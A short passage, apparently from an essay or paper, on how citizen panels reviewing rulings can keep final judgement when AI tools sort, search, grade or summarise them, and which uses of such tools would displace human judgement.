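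Citizens keep the final judgement when a tool sorts the rulings, because they still decide each one they read. They also keep it when a search tool returns the original pages, or when a tool grades the rulings, provided that members judge a random sample without seeing the grades and that their verdicts define what counts as an error. They lose it if a summary replaces the file, if the grader's uncorrected count becomes the official error rate, or if they read only the rulings the grader has flagged. Ho and colleagues similarly say that agencies may use AI to aid human judgement but not to displace it. An agency's reviewers can at least go back to the full file when a tool seems wrong, but panel members with an hour per ruling usually could not, so summaries would need the closest watch.
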